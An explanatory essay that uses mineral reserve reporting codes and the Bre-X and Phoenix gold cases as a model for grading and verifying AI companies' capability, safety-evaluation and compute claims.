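# Mineral Reserve Reporting as a Model for Disclosing AI Capability and Compute Claims

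## How a mineral reserve code works, and which AI claims it might cover

A mineral reserve code is a set of disclosure rules for mining companies. It fixes the categories a company may use when telling investors how much metal is in the ground, makes a named expert responsible for the estimate, and requires the company to publish the data and assumptions behind it. Canada's regulators wrote their code after a series of mining scandals in the late 1990s, the best known being the Bre-X gold fraud. *Understanding National Instrument 43-101*, a guide from the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum (CIM), describes the code's aim as reducing "misleading, unsupported, or exaggerated claims about mineral projects".

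AI companies, like mining companies, make announcements that outsiders can often do little to check. They publish test scores, report that a model is safe to release and promise data centres measured in gigawatts. Whether the mechanisms in a mineral reserve code could constrain such claims depends on what those mechanisms do and how much they rely on features specific to mineral deposits.

A mining company knows far more about its deposit than investors do, and they cannot inspect it themselves. A company looking for gold has walked the ground, holds the drill core and has seen every assay (a laboratory measurement of how much metal a sample contains), while the investor has only a press release. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Left alone, it rewards exaggeration, because an honest announcement and an inflated one look the same from outside. The company doesn't fully know the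 deposit either, because drill holes are narrow and far apart, and it has to infer what lies between them. A disclosure rule can't make a deposit better known than the drilling allows, but it can force the company to reveal how well it knows the deposit, in words that mean the same thing from one company to the next.

### Five categories

A mineral reserve code depends on the distinction between a resource and a reserve. A *mineral resource* is mineralised material with reasonable prospects of eventual economic extraction. The *International Reporting Template* (2024) from CRIRSCO, the Committee for Mineral Reserves International Reporting Standards, which keeps the national definitions consistent, interprets this as "more likely than not". Rock that nobody could plausibly mine at a profit doesn't count as a resource, however many holes the company has drilled in it. A *mineral reserve* is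 the part of a resource that a study shows the company can mine economically.

Geologists classify resources by how well they know the deposit. In an *inferred* resource, sampling is thin, and the evidence is enough to infer but not demonstrate that the mineralisation continues from one hole to the next. In an *indicated* resource, the evidence demonstrates continuity, and the estimate is good enough to plan a mine around. In a *measured* resource, the evidence confirms continuity, and the expert has no reasonable doubt that tonnage and grade lie within close limits. CRIRSCO calls the boundary between categories "a matter for skilled judgement".

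Reserves come in two categories, *probable* and *proved*. To turn a resource into a reserve, the company has to work through what the codes call *modifying factors*: the mining method, processing, cost, price, permits, law, and the effect on people living nearby. The resource estimate is mostly geology, and the modifying factors cover everything else that decides whether the deposit will be mined.

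Indicated material can become only a probable reserve. Measured material can become a proved reserve, or a probable one if the expert has doubts about any of the modifying factors. Inferred material cannot be converted directly to a reserve. More drilling must first upgrade it to indicated, and although CRIRSCO expects that most inferred material would be upgraded this way, companies may not assume so.

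A reserve's category in effect depends on the weaker of two confidences, one in the geology and the other in factors such as permits and prices. If a company has a signed sales contract, every permit and a plant already running, but has drilled only to the indicated standard, its reserve is still probable, because certainty about the other factors can't make up for less certain geology. If the drilling is excellent but a permit is in doubt, the reserve is also probable, though the expert can raise it to proved once the permit question is resolved.

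The codes also require at least a pre-feasibility study before a company can report a reserve. This study selects a preferred way of mining and processing and includes a financial analysis. A scoping study, the first rough look at a project's economics, is not enough. A company can report a reserve before the mine exists or every approval has been granted, but CRIRSCO asks for a reasonable expectation of getting the permits and no known material obstacle to getting them.

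### An invented gold deposit

An example shows how far a headline number can shrink. Suppose a company's drilling supports a measured resource of 4 million tonnes at 2.5 grams of gold per tonne, an indicated resource of 10 million tonnes at 2.0 grams, and an inferred resource of 14 million tonnes at 1.5 grams. Contained metal is tonnage multiplied by grade, so the measured resource holds 10 million grams, or about 320,000 troy ounces at 31.1 grams per ounce. The same calculation gives 640,000 ounces indicated and 680,000 inferred. A promoter would add the three and announce 1.6 million ounces.

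The inferred ounces cannot become a reserve, so they are excluded first. Engineers then design an open pit for a pre-feasibility study, using an assumed gold price. The pit reaches 80% of the measured gold and 70% of the indicated, and the rest is too deep to mine at a profit. Suppose mining also leaves behind 5% of the ore in the pit and picks up enough waste rock to add 10% to the tonnage. The waste contains no gold, so the average grade falls from about 2.2 grams to about 2.0.

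| Step | Gold (ounces) | Share of the promoter's total |
|---|---|---|
| All three resource categories added together | 1,640,000 | 100% |
| Without the inferred material | 960,000 | 59% |
| Inside the planned pit | 710,000 | 43% |
| After mining losses (the reserve) | 670,000 | 41% |
| Gold the plant recovers, at 90% | 600,000 | 37% |

The last step reclassifies some of the ore without changing the total. A quarter of the measured ore in the pit lies under a stream, and the company expects a permit to divert the stream but does not have it yet. The expert therefore classifies that quarter as probable rather than proved. This leaves the company with 180,000 ounces of proved reserve and 490,000 of probable. Companies usually state reserves at the point where ore reaches the plant, so the last row of the table is not part of the reserve figure. They have to say which point they used.

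The hill holds the same gold in every row, and each row is true if it is labelled correctly. Quoting the first row as though it were the fourth is misleading. Canada's rule, the Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023), or NI 43-101, prohibits companies from adding inferred resources to the other categories. CRIRSCO allows combined figures if the separate ones appear too. NI 43-101 also bans quoting the gross value of metal in the ground. Without that ban, the promoter could have assumed a price of $3,000 an ounce and advertised nearly five billion dollars' worth of gold without mentioning the cost of extracting it.

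The CRIRSCO template also discourages spurious precision. In its example, 10,863,000 tonnes at 8.23% becomes 11 million tonnes at 8.2%. Companies should usually give inferred figures to only one significant figure, preceded by "approximately". Under the template, they should also call the result an estimate, never a calculation.

Reserves can also be moved back to resources. If the gold price fell permanently and the pit was no longer profitable, the company would have to remove the affected ounces from its reserve statement and report them as resources again. It does not have to do this for a price drop it expects to be short, which leaves some room for it to be too optimistic about how long a drop will last.

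### Who signs, who visits, who checks

Categories would mean little if a company's marketing staff could choose them, so NI 43-101 requires a *qualified person* to provide or approve all scientific and technical disclosure about a property that matters to the company's value. Australia and CRIRSCO use the term "competent person". The qualified person is an individual engineer or geoscientist with a degree or equivalent accreditation, at least five years in the field, and experience relevant to the project. Under CRIRSCO's standard, years spent on vein-type tin would probably count as relevant experience for gold in erratic veins, but years spent on massive base-metal deposits might not.

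The person must also belong to a professional association that can suspend or expel its members. Canadian regulators will "rarely grant" exemptions from this requirement, according to their guidance to the rule, the Ontario Securities Commission's *Companion Policy 43-101CP Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023). The reasoning is presumably that an expert whose career depends on a licence has more to lose than any single client could make up for.

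NI 43-101 requires an independent qualified person only in certain cases, chiefly when a company first joins the public market, when it first discloses resources or reserves on an important property, and when a total changes by 100% or more. Employees and shareholders of the company do not qualify as independent, nor does a consultant who has earned most of their income from it over the past three years. But the company still chooses and pays the consultant. Established producers, those with mining revenue of at least C$30 million in the latest year and C$90 million over three, can mostly use their own staff. The independence rule most affects small exploration companies, which have no production record against which to judge their promises.

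A public *technical report* sets out the data, methods and assumptions behind the qualified person's estimate. It must draw on all the available relevant data. Each qualified person signs a certificate stating their qualifications, any earlier involvement with the property, whether they are independent, and which parts of the report they are responsible for. They also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, those parts include everything needed to avoid misleading readers. The company must keep the assay certificates and drill logs for seven years. Qualified persons may not add a blanket disclaimer telling readers not to rely on the report.

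At least one of the responsible qualified persons must visit the site. The regulators call this visit "particularly important", and that person cannot delegate it. If an early-stage property is under snow or otherwise inaccessible, the visit can be delayed, but the company must disclose that nobody has gone, explain why, and arrange the visit as soon as practical. A visit lets a professional check whether the drilling happened and whether the rock resembles its description, though it doesn't prove the resource estimate.

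Companies that publish weak estimates must include warnings with them. A company may publish an early economic study that relies on inferred resources, for instance, if it states that the resources are too speculative to count as reserves and that the study's results may never come about. Canada's NI 43-101 requires "equal prominence" for such warnings, which regulators take to mean that the warning must appear in the same type size as the claim and near it, every time the claim appears. In Australia, the caution must match the claim in font, size and colour, according to ACB News' *ASX Tightens Disclosure Expectations for Listed Mining Companies* (2025).

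Regulators do not approve each estimate before it is published. The Canadian guidance states only that disclosure and technical reports "may be subject to review". When a company first announces a resource in a press release, it generally has 45 days to file the technical report, so investors can trade on the number for weeks before anyone outside the company sees the basis for it. Companies and qualified persons are held to account afterwards, in several ways. Securities regulators check samples of filings, and CSA (2025), a notice from the umbrella body of Canada's provincial regulators, refers to deficiencies found in reviews of routine disclosure, of prospectuses and of particular issues. Misleading disclosure is an offence. Investors can in some circumstances sue the qualified person despite any disclaimer, and the professional association can end that person's career. The company and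 its directors remain primarily responsible for what the public is told, and they cannot transfer that responsibility to the qualified person.

The codes also don't prescribe an estimation method. The expert must choose and defend a way of filling in the space between drill holes, such as kriging, polygons or block models. *Corporate Finance Update*, published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, made this point after ASIC noticed more companies advertising "JORC compliant" resources. JORC, Australia's code, governs public reporting, not how a competent person arrives at a number, so "compliant" sounds like a verdict on the estimate when it describes only the reporting.

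### Shared definitions, different legal force

The national codes resemble one another because the people who wrote them deliberately aligned them. CRIRSCO's *International Reporting Template* (2013) traces the effort to an international committee that mining institutes set up in 1994. The current template has sixteen standard definitions, which the member codes use word for word or nearly so. The template is "advisory only", and any national code overrides it.

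Each country gives its reporting rules legal force in its own way. Canada does so most directly, because NI 43-101 is itself securities law. It takes its category definitions from CIM, a professional institute, and regulators enforce them. In Australia, a joint committee of two professional institutes and the minerals industry's association writes the code. The stock exchange's listing rules require listed companies to follow it, as the law firm Dentons (2024) explains. In the United States, the binding rule is S-K 1300, a Securities and Exchange Commission regulation, although CRIRSCO's *Documentation* lists a professional text, the SME Guide, as the American member of the family. Kirkham (2025), in a talk on CRIRSCO's framework, describes S-K 1300 and the Canadian rule's report form as regulation that companies must consider in addition to the template.

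The common vocabulary lets a foreign company report in Canada using the Australian categories, provided its technical report explains any material differences. Both countries are revising their rules, however. Canadian regulators proposed a replacement for NI 43-101 in June 2025, and BCSC's *43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects*, the British Columbia regulator's index of the rule's versions, still lists the replacement as a proposal. JORC (2026) reported in March that Australia's revised code was heading into final review.

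The weakest part of a reserve code is *reconciliation*, which means comparing an earlier estimate with a later one or with what the mine actually produced. It is also the only part that shows whether past estimates were accurate. CRIRSCO recommends reconciling revised figures with the old ones, but only in guidance, and it accepts a brief comment. NI 43-101 requires a company to reconcile its press release with the technical report that follows, which tests consistency more than accuracy. The 2024 draft of the Australian code would call for more, according to Mallesons' *Your guide to the 2024 draft JORC Code* (2024).

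### Three kinds of AI claim

AI companies make at least three sorts of claim that a code like this might reach.

A *capability claim* is a statement about what a model can do, usually a test score. Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 80% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The figure depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. Solving 80% on the first try is a stronger result than solving 80% when the model gets a hundred tries at each problem and any success counts. Mining has a similar rule that a company may not quote ounces of contained metal unless it also gives the tonnage and the grade, because a million ounces in a small amount of rich rock is a very different prospect from the same metal spread thinly through a large amount.

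A *safety-evaluation claim* is a statement that tests show a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability or tendency, or that its safeguards work. For example, a developer might report that its model cannot guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The mining analogy fits poorly here because reserve categories grade evidence that something is present, while the reassuring safety claims are about absence. A geologist who drills three holes and finds no gold has learned little about whether the hill contains any, and none of the five categories describes ground that is reliably barren. A scheme for safety claims would have to grade how thoroughly the testers looked, which mining codes do only indirectly. The readership also differs, since CRIRSCO's standard is what investors and their advisers would reasonably expect to find, whereas a wrong safety claim can hurt people who are not investors.

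A *compute claim* is a statement about computing capacity that a company has built, contracted or planned, often in gigawatts of electrical power. A company might announce two gigawatts of data centres by the end of next year. Of the three kinds of claim, this one fits a reserve code most closely. A data centre is a physical site that an inspector can visit, and it moves through recognisable stages from a plan to *energised capacity*, which has a power connection and can run. Grid connections, permits, financing and chip deliveries look much like modifying factors. Adding the capacity of a campus that exists only as a land option to that of one already running seems similar to adding inferred ounces to proved ones.

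Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI reporting code that combines fixed categories, a named accountable expert and a supporting report, though people have proposed some of these parts. The parallels above are illustrations, as is the following list, which turns each of six features of the mining codes into a question about an AI claim.

- Categories: does the claim carry a label from a short, fixed list, and do the weaker grades stay out of the total?
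- Modifying factors: has the company disclosed the practical conditions on which the figure depends, and do doubts about them lower the label?
- Accountable expert: has a named individual with relevant experience signed, and can anyone discipline that person?
- Published basis: can an outsider read the data, methods and assumptions, and how long after the headline?
- Inspection: has the expert, or someone independent of the company, examined the model or the building directly?
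- Reconciliation: does anyone go back later and compare the claim with what happened?

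## The Bre-X fraud and the Canadian rule that followed

Bre-X Minerals, whose collapse prompted the Canadian rule, was a small exploration firm in Calgary. In 1993, on the advice of the geologist John Felderhof, it bought into a gold prospect at Busang, in the jungle of Indonesian Borneo. Earlier explorers had drilled there and found some gold, so the purchase did not look odd. Felderhof became vice-president of exploration, and another geologist, Michael de Guzman, ran the project on site.

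De Guzman's first estimate was about 2 million ounces, according to North of 60 Mining News (2023), a trade newspaper. The reported resource reached 30 million ounces in 1995, 60 million in 1996 and finally about 70 million. Prosecutors later built part of a case on four of the company's announcements. The estimates in them rose from 514 million tonnes at 2.4 grams of gold per tonne to 889 million tonnes at 2.5 grams, according to *Felderhof acquitted*, a report in the Canadian mining newspaper The Northern Miner. That is an increase from about 40 million ounces to 71 million. The grade barely changed, so almost all of the reported growth came from extra tonnage.

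Felderhof said the property might hold far more, perhaps 200 million ounces. North of 60 maintains that the company never formally claimed this, but investors who sued in the United States alleged that it had by February 1997, according to the court's opinion in *McNamara v. Bre-X*. The same opinion gives a share price of C$2.85 in early 1995 and C$224.75 a year later. The company's market value peaked at nearly C$6 billion, according to *Proposed Improvements to NI-43-101* by Day (2026), a consultant at the mining firm SRK.

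Bre-X had a pre-feasibility study, which a company now needs before it can report a reserve, even though the rock held only traces of gold. The engineering firm Kilborn wrote the study, and Stockex (1997), a newsletter, quoted the study's resource figure as 645,752,000 tonnes at 2.19 grams of gold per tonne.

### Freeport's four holes

The Indonesian government pressed Bre-X to share the deposit, and in February 1997 the company announced a deal under which the American miner Freeport-McMoRan would run the future mine. Freeport wanted to check the deposit before committing.

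Freeport's geologists had doubts before they drilled. Bre-X, the assay laboratory and Kilborn each had a database with a different number of samples, according to The Northern Miner's *R. vs. Felderhof*, a commentary on the later trial. Repeat assays of the crushed rock also varied so widely that Freeport considered the results unusable. It then drilled four *twin holes*, each about a metre and a half from an earlier Bre-X hole, to check Bre-X's results. Freeport's holes showed almost no gold where Bre-X's had shown ore.

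De Guzman fell to his death from a helicopter that March, on his way to meet the Freeport team. Bre-X hired Strathcona Mineral Services, a Toronto consultancy, to investigate. At their first meeting on 19 March, a company representative asked whether someone might have tainted the samples. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses* reports that Strathcona thought this "most unlikely" because there were so many samples. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 from the supposedly rich zone alone.

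Strathcona changed its mind after drilling six twin holes of its own. In early May it reported tampering of a scale, duration and precision "without precedent in the history of mining anywhere in the world", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *All That Glitters ... Bre-X Mystery Deepens*. The Toronto Stock Exchange delisted Bre-X the same month. Heffernan (2019), in *How CIM helped an industry rocked by scandal*, writes that the scandal wiped out $3 billion in investments.

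### How the gold got past an honest laboratory

Someone had been *salting* the samples, or adding gold from elsewhere. According to North of 60, de Guzman began with filings from his wedding ring, later bought about $61,000 worth of panned gold from local people, and kept the amounts realistic enough to avoid suspicion. Police dropped their investigation in 1999, so no criminal trial for the salting tested that account.

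Strathcona's audit cleared the laboratory, Indo Assay. Its work was of a good standard, and its results matched the gold in the samples it received, according to The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X*. But Bre-X controlled those samples until they reached the laboratory. Explorers normally split each drill core, a long cylinder of rock, lengthwise. They send one part to the laboratory and keep the rest so that anyone who doubts a result can test it. Bre-X instead crushed its core at its jungle camp, although it had said otherwise, and bags of crushed rock are easy to tamper with. The gold that Indo Assay correctly measured had been added to the samples.

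Hiring more laboratories would not have exposed the fraud. After Freeport's results came out, Kilborn sent crushed core to Indo Assay and two Canadian laboratories as a check, and all three got comparable numbers because they were measuring salted powder. The only clue in the repeat assays was the scatter that had bothered Freeport. Coarse gold grains cause scatter because one scoop of powder may contain a grain and the next may not. Genuine deposits with coarse gold also produce scatter, so the scatter alone did not prove that the samples had been salted.

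A second assay can reveal only errors made after the sample reaches the laboratory. A twin hole, drilled beside the original, repeats the whole process, from drilling and bagging to crushing, transport and assay, with different people in charge. When an outsider reruns a test on an AI model, as later happened with OpenAI's o3 model and the FrontierMath mathematics test, the check is closer to a twin hole than to a second assay.

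Bre-X's consultants also relied on data the company gave them. The Northern Miner's *New rules would have exposed Busang* reports that Freeport's audit found the technical team had concealed duplicate sample numbers covering 3,864 assays in 25 holes. One set of results showed ore, while the other was mostly below the laboratory's detection limit. The consultants estimating the resource never received the duplicates.

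They could still have done better. The Northern Miner accuses Kilborn of typing Bre-X's numbers into its own spreadsheets without verifying them. MRDI, a consultancy that reviewed the exploration work, called it "of a high industry standard", a phrase preserved in The Northern Miner's *Busang criticisms led to distortion*. The gold itself also looked wrong. The grains were large and rounded, as river gold is, and Bre-X's metallurgical consultants saw nothing unusual in a text that one Freeport geologist called "the best description of an alluvial gold grain ever written". (Alluvial gold is gold that a river has carried.)

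### One prosecution

The authorities brought only one prosecution, according to International Business Times' *Bre-X gold scam figure not guilty on all counts*. In 1999 the Ontario Securities Commission charged Felderhof with four counts of insider trading and four of misleading disclosure. It alleged he had sold C$84 million of Bre-X shares while he had information that investors did not. The trial opened in 2000, stalled while the Commission tried and failed to have the judge removed, and resumed in 2005. In July 2007 Judge Peter Hryn acquitted him on every count.

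The insider trading charges concerned disputes over who owned the property and had little to do with the salting. On the charges of misleading disclosure, Hryn accepted that the resource estimates were false. But Ontario law excuses a person who did not know a disclosure was false and could not have found out through "reasonable diligence", and Hryn concluded that Felderhof had taken all reasonable care. He relied heavily on the number of other professionals who had looked at Busang and noticed nothing. In his view, Strathcona had recognised the signs with the benefit of hindsight.

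The Northern Miner thought Felderhof might well be innocent but found this reasoning weak. It argued that the other professionals may not have been diligent either, and that Freeport's geologists had spotted problems in the data without the benefit of hindsight. The criticism seems right. If a court judges one person's care by what everyone around them did, people in a lax industry can defend themselves by pointing to its habits. A written rule about how to verify data would probably have given the judge a firmer standard, and Canada had few such rules in 1997.

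Canada had National Policy 2-A, a guide dating from 1971. Bourassa (2000), in *Should the VALMIN Code Be Mandatory?*, explains that the policy only described how to write technical reports that other laws required, and did not itself require companies to file any. It also had no resource categories, so a company had to call anything short of a reserve "mineralisation".

### The task force

The Ontario Securities Commission and the Toronto Stock Exchange responded by setting up a Mining Standards Task Force, which published an interim report in June 1998 and a final report with 66 recommendations in February 1999. Much of its plan followed Australia's code, which required a "competent person" to sign resource and reserve estimates. The task force went further by proposing that Canada's "qualified person" also be responsible for exploration results, such as an announcement that a new hole had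 struck gold.

The Northern Miner's *Mining Standards Task Force calls for licensure, tighter rules* describes several proposals in the interim report that addressed failures at Busang. In an interim guideline, the task force's technical consultants told explorers to keep at least a quarter of each core and to sample in secure enclosures. The task force wanted duplicate checks on at least one sample in twenty when a laboratory was foreign or belonged to the company, and it wanted the exchange to have the power to order independent verification at any time. It also asked professional bodies to stop their members from signing confidentiality agreements that conflicted with a duty to report matters of public interest. Companies that had examined Busang as possible partners had signed such agreements with Bre-X and could not disclose what they knew.

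The task force did not recommend making independent drilling mandatory, even though Freeport's twin holes had exposed Bre-X and independent drilling had exposed several other salting schemes. Its co-chair, Morley Carscallen, said that a twin hole was only one way to verify data and that the qualified person should decide whether a project needed one. This is reasonable for most projects, but it lets the profession that had just missed the fraud decide whether to use the most decisive test.

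The plan also needed a body that could discipline the experts, but Ontario did not license geoscientists, and the province's engineering association had refused to admit them. A law passed in June 2000 created a licensing body in time for the new rule, National Instrument 43-101, which came into force on 1 February 2001.

A minority of those who commented on the draft rule argued that it would hamper exploration with costs and divert money from drilling without preventing fraud. The regulators partly agreed. Although they were responding to a fraud, they expected the rule to work mainly against exaggeration. The British Columbia Securities Commission's *Advance Notice of National Instrument 43-101 and Related Documents* (2000) records their support for a commenter who thought that nothing would prevent outright fraud, but that the rule would help against "misleading, incomplete and overzealous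 press releases".

### Would the rule have stopped Bre-X?

The rule's categories and required wording would have made the figure of 200 million ounces much less exciting. A company that wants to quote a quantity it has not drilled well enough to call a resource must present it as an exploration target. It must give a range, explain the basis for it, and state nearby that the figure is conceptual and that further drilling may never confirm a resource.

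Bre-X's 71 million ounces would have met the tests for the resource categories, which depend on continuity between drill holes. Someone who salts the samples consistently creates that continuity, and more salted holes would have justified a higher category. The modifying factors would not have exposed the fraud either, because an engineer can design a pit, cost a plant and check the permits without asking whether the assays are genuine.

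Naming a qualified person might have achieved little at first, because the company could have named Felderhof. If Hryn was right about him, Felderhof would have signed in good faith. The threat of losing a licence also presumably does little to deter someone already committing a serious crime.

The independence requirement looks more promising. Bre-X would have needed a report from an independent qualified person by early 1996, when it sought its Toronto listing, and probably sooner, when it first announced a resource. The Northern Miner expected the story to unravel at about this point. The expert would have had to disclose whether anyone had taken independent samples, and sceptics would have read in a public document that nobody had. The company could not then have refused twin holes.

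That could well have happened, but only if investors had read the report and cared about the answer while the share price was soaring. The Northern Miner's *Setting New Standards* conceded that the recommendations gave investors "the tools to protect themselves" and did not protect them directly. Busang had also already had outside reviewers, and an independent expert who starts from the company's crushed samples will get the same result as the company.

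A site visit could have exposed the crushing, but only if the visitor knew what to look for. One visitor to Busang made a videotape that showed crushers, sample splitters and bags of ground rock at the camp, and the tape later became part of the evidence that the samples had not gone straight to the laboratory. An expert who came only to confirm that drilling was under way would have found nothing wrong, because the drill rigs and rock were real.

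The data verification requirement is the part of the rule most likely to have caught the fraud. The qualified person must describe how they verified the data and explain any failure to do so, and the technical report has a chapter on sample preparation and security. An honest chapter on Busang would have shown that company staff crushed the core at the camp and kept no matching half. To hide this, somebody would have had to lie in a signed public document. Short pieces of uncrushed core did survive, and a qualified person who personally sent those to a laboratory would have got very different results from the company's. But the rule lets the qualified person do less than this, provided they disclose the limits of their verification.

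### The proposed replacement

Regulators have had to enforce the rule. Between 2020 and 2023, interventions by Ontario's staff led companies to amend and refile 54 technical reports, according to Mondaq's *Digging Deeper II*. In June 2025 the provincial regulators proposed to repeal the instrument and replace it with a shorter one. Comments closed that October, and CIM's *National Instrument 43-101* (2025) reported in December that the regulators were drafting the final version. In May 2026 they were still making minor changes to the old rule, such as updating the title of another regulation it mentions, in the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026). They had apparently not issued the new rule by early December 2026.

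The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101* (2025) would strengthen the parts of the rule most relevant to fraud. Companies could no longer delay a site visit because of the season. They had rarely done so in recent years, and the regulators found that those that did had not refiled their reports after the visit, as required. A separate chapter of each report would give the date and length of the visit and what the expert observed.

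Verification would apply to every chapter. The regulators found that many qualified persons verified only exploration and drilling data and neglected subjects such as metallurgy and mining methods. At Busang, the river-worn grains turned up in the metallurgical work.

The draft would also extend the ban on disclaimers to any scientific or technical disclosure. Companies have been putting them in documents other than the technical report. More companies would need independent experts, because the revenue an established producer needs to be exempt would rise by more than 80%, to C$55 million in the latest year and C$165 million over three years. Foreign companies could no longer report under the Australian categories.

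Lexpert's *NI 43-101 reform*, written by lawyers at the firm Cassels, argues that the changes probably fall short of the overhaul the industry needs. Its main concern is Canada's competitiveness as a place to finance mines. The more important gap for preventing another Busang is in the new chapter on site visits, which would require the expert to report "any confirmation sampling or testing conducted" but would still allow the expert to visit, take no samples and file the report.

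## The Phoenix gold project, an estimate cut by 88% under the rules

Somebody faked the gold at Busang when Canada had few rules to prevent it. The Phoenix project in Ontario went wrong even though the gold was real, the laboratories were independent and the new rule, NI 43-101, was fully in force. Its owner, Rubicon Minerals, acquired the property in 2002 and spent years drilling a deposit called F2, which lies partly under a lake. In June 2013 the consultancy SRK estimated that F2 held about 3.3 million ounces of gold. In January 2016 SRK cut its estimate to 413,000 ounces.

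*Technical Report for the Phoenix Gold Project, Red Lake, Ontario* (Bernier, Cole and colleagues, 2016), SRK's account of the second estimate, compares it with the first.

| Category | 2013 | 2016 | Change in ounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicated | 4.12 million tonnes at 8.52 g/t: 1,129,000 oz | 492,000 tonnes at 6.73 g/t: 106,000 oz | −91% |
| Inferred | 7.45 million tonnes at 9.26 g/t: 2,219,000 oz | 1.52 million tonnes at 6.28 g/t: 307,000 oz | −86% |
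| Sum | 3,348,000 oz | 413,000 oz | −88% |

The bottom row, a sum that the Canadian rule forbids companies to publish, appears here only to show the scale of the cut.

The arithmetic for the indicated part is correct. In 2013, 4.12 million tonnes at 8.52 grams per tonne contained 35.1 million grams of gold, or 1.129 million troy ounces. In 2016, 492,000 tonnes at 6.73 grams per tonne contained 3.3 million grams, or 106,000 ounces. SRK had kept 12% of the rock at 79% of the grade, which left a little over 9% of the gold, so most of the loss came from the drop in tonnage. Both estimates used the same cut-off grade, counting only rock with at least 4 grams of gold per tonne, so a lower gold price doesn't explain the loss.

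### Where the ounces went

After the data cutoff for the 2013 estimate, Rubicon drilled another 94,600 metres of core, mostly in the gaps between older holes, and dug about 10 kilometres of underground workings. The old model was based on the assumption that rich gold continued from one hole to the next. The new holes and tunnels showed that it often stopped in between.

SRK concluded that narrow bands of sheared rock, cutting across the main rock layers, controlled where the high-grade gold lay. The earlier drill holes had run nearly parallel to those bands, according to Rubicon Minerals' *Rubicon Updates Mineral Resource Statement for the Phoenix Gold Project* (2016). A hole that runs along a narrow band instead of across it can make the band look much thicker than it is. When SRK redrew the high-grade zones, their total volume was 17% of the 2013 figure.

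A few very rich samples also greatly affected the estimate. One big zone contained 1,419 samples, and capping just eight of them at 120 grams per tonne lowered the zone's average grade by 40%. In 2016 SRK capped rich samples more tightly and limited how far each could raise the estimated grade of the surrounding rock. Without those two steps, the same drilling and zones would have given 1.34 million ounces instead of 413,000. No careful geologist would publish the uncapped number, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on a choice that Bernier and colleagues call "subjective".

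The inferred estimate also fell because SRK left some areas out altogether. Of the 1.9 million inferred ounces removed, 1.35 million were in a 40-metre layer of rock under the lake bed, scattered outside the modelled zones, or more than 1,220 metres down. Nobody had shown that this gold was absent. SRK had become stricter about what the evidence could support, and in its report it recommended more drilling to check whether it had been too strict at depth.

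### Three reassuring checks

Rubicon had tested the old model, and the results looked good. In 2011 it took two bulk samples of about 1,000 tonnes each from underground, and a laboratory measured 7.6 and 8.6 grams of gold per tonne, well above SRK's estimates for those spots. The Northern Miner's *Rubicon boosts grade confidence with Phoenix drill program* reported that later drilling at 25-metre spacing confirmed the expected grade and continuity. The first trial stope, an underground chamber from which miners extract ore, then yielded 5.03 grams per tonne, 4% more than the 4.85 in SRK's model. Rubicon published this result in *Underground Activities Temporarily Suspended at the Phoenix Gold Project* (2015), the same press release that announced the halt in mining.

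A bulk sample or a single stope measures grade in one place, usually a place where the company already expects gold. It can't show how far the gold extends, which was the geological model's main error at Phoenix. Anyone who checked an AI model's test score by rerunning a few questions the developer chose could make the same mistake.

The mill's overall results are also a poor test, though they look far worse. In 2015 it processed 57,793 tonnes averaging 2.89 grams of gold per tonne, compared with about 8 grams assumed in the 2013 plan, and produced 4,906 ounces. But only 17% of that feed came from the main zone. The rest was waste rock and low-grade material from the deposit's edge, which operators commonly use to start up a new mill. The miners got better evidence underground. As they prepared the test stopes, they found the gold-bearing rock narrower than expected, hard to trace from one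 level to the next, and hard to tell by eye from the rock around it.

### A mine without a reserve

The mineral reserves chapter in SRK's 2016 report is a single sentence stating that there are none. Rubicon had nevertheless started sinking the shaft and laying the mill's foundations in 2012, finished the mill in 2015 and poured its first gold that June. *Rubicon grows Phoenix resource*, a MINING.COM article, explains that the company skipped the feasibility stage and relied on a preliminary economic assessment, an early study that counted inferred resources.

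That assessment projected 2.19 million ounces of production over 13 years and an after-tax return of 27% (Rubicon Minerals, *Rubicon Reports Positive Results for New Preliminary Economic Assessment*, 2013). To recover that much gold, the mill would have needed rock containing about 2.4 million ounces. The indicated resource held only 1.1 million, so at least roughly half the planned gold had to come from inferred material.

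The press release disclosed this, repeating the required caution about inferred resources and warning that deciding to build without a feasibility study carried additional risks. It also quoted the chief executive, Michael Lalonde, calling the estimate and the assessment "conservative". Professional investors still financed the project. Royal Gold agreed in 2014 to provide US$75 million under a streaming deal, in which a financier pays for a share of a mine's future gold, and a subsidiary of the Canada Pension Plan's investment arm agreed in 2015 to lend US$50 million.

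The project didn't qualify to report a reserve under the code, but that didn't stop anyone from building. A feasibility study might have saved Rubicon if the engineers had insisted on closer drilling first. But a study that only excluded the inferred ounces would still have relied on the indicated ounces, which fell by 91%.

The code worked better when the estimate had to be corrected. Rubicon published the new estimate on 11 January 2016 with a line-by-line comparison and a list of causes. It named the four SRK professionals responsible and stated that it no longer considered the 2013 assessment correct. The full technical report followed on 25 February, the last of the 45 days the rule allows. Because both estimates used the same categories and cut-off, any shareholder could see what had been removed. A company free to choose its own terms could have made the two estimates harder to compare.

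The correction still came two and a half years after the original estimate, when the mill had already been built. NI 43-101 required Rubicon to explain the new estimate, but it had not required the company, before construction, to do the drilling that discredited the old one. Rubicon, which ended up in bankruptcy protection, spent a total of $770 million exploring and developing Phoenix, according to *GOLD*, a later Canadian Mining Journal news item.

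### Rebuilding the estimate

In 2017, new managers hired a different consultancy, Golder Associates, and, unusually, paid another firm to review all of Golder's work. Geologists began recording how each piece of core had sat in the ground, to project the gold-bearing structures from one hole to the next. Canadian Mining Journal's *Rubicon Rising?* reports that Golder required an average drill spacing of 15 metres for measured resources, 30 for indicated and 60 for inferred. Rubicon had previously used 50 to 70 metres for indicated and inferred resources.

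| Estimate | Measured and indicated (oz) | Inferred (oz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,129,000 | 2,219,000 |
| 2016 | 106,000 | 307,000 |
| 2018 | 281,000 | 749,000 |
| 2019 | 589,000 | 540,000 |
| 2020 | 811,000 | 464,000 |

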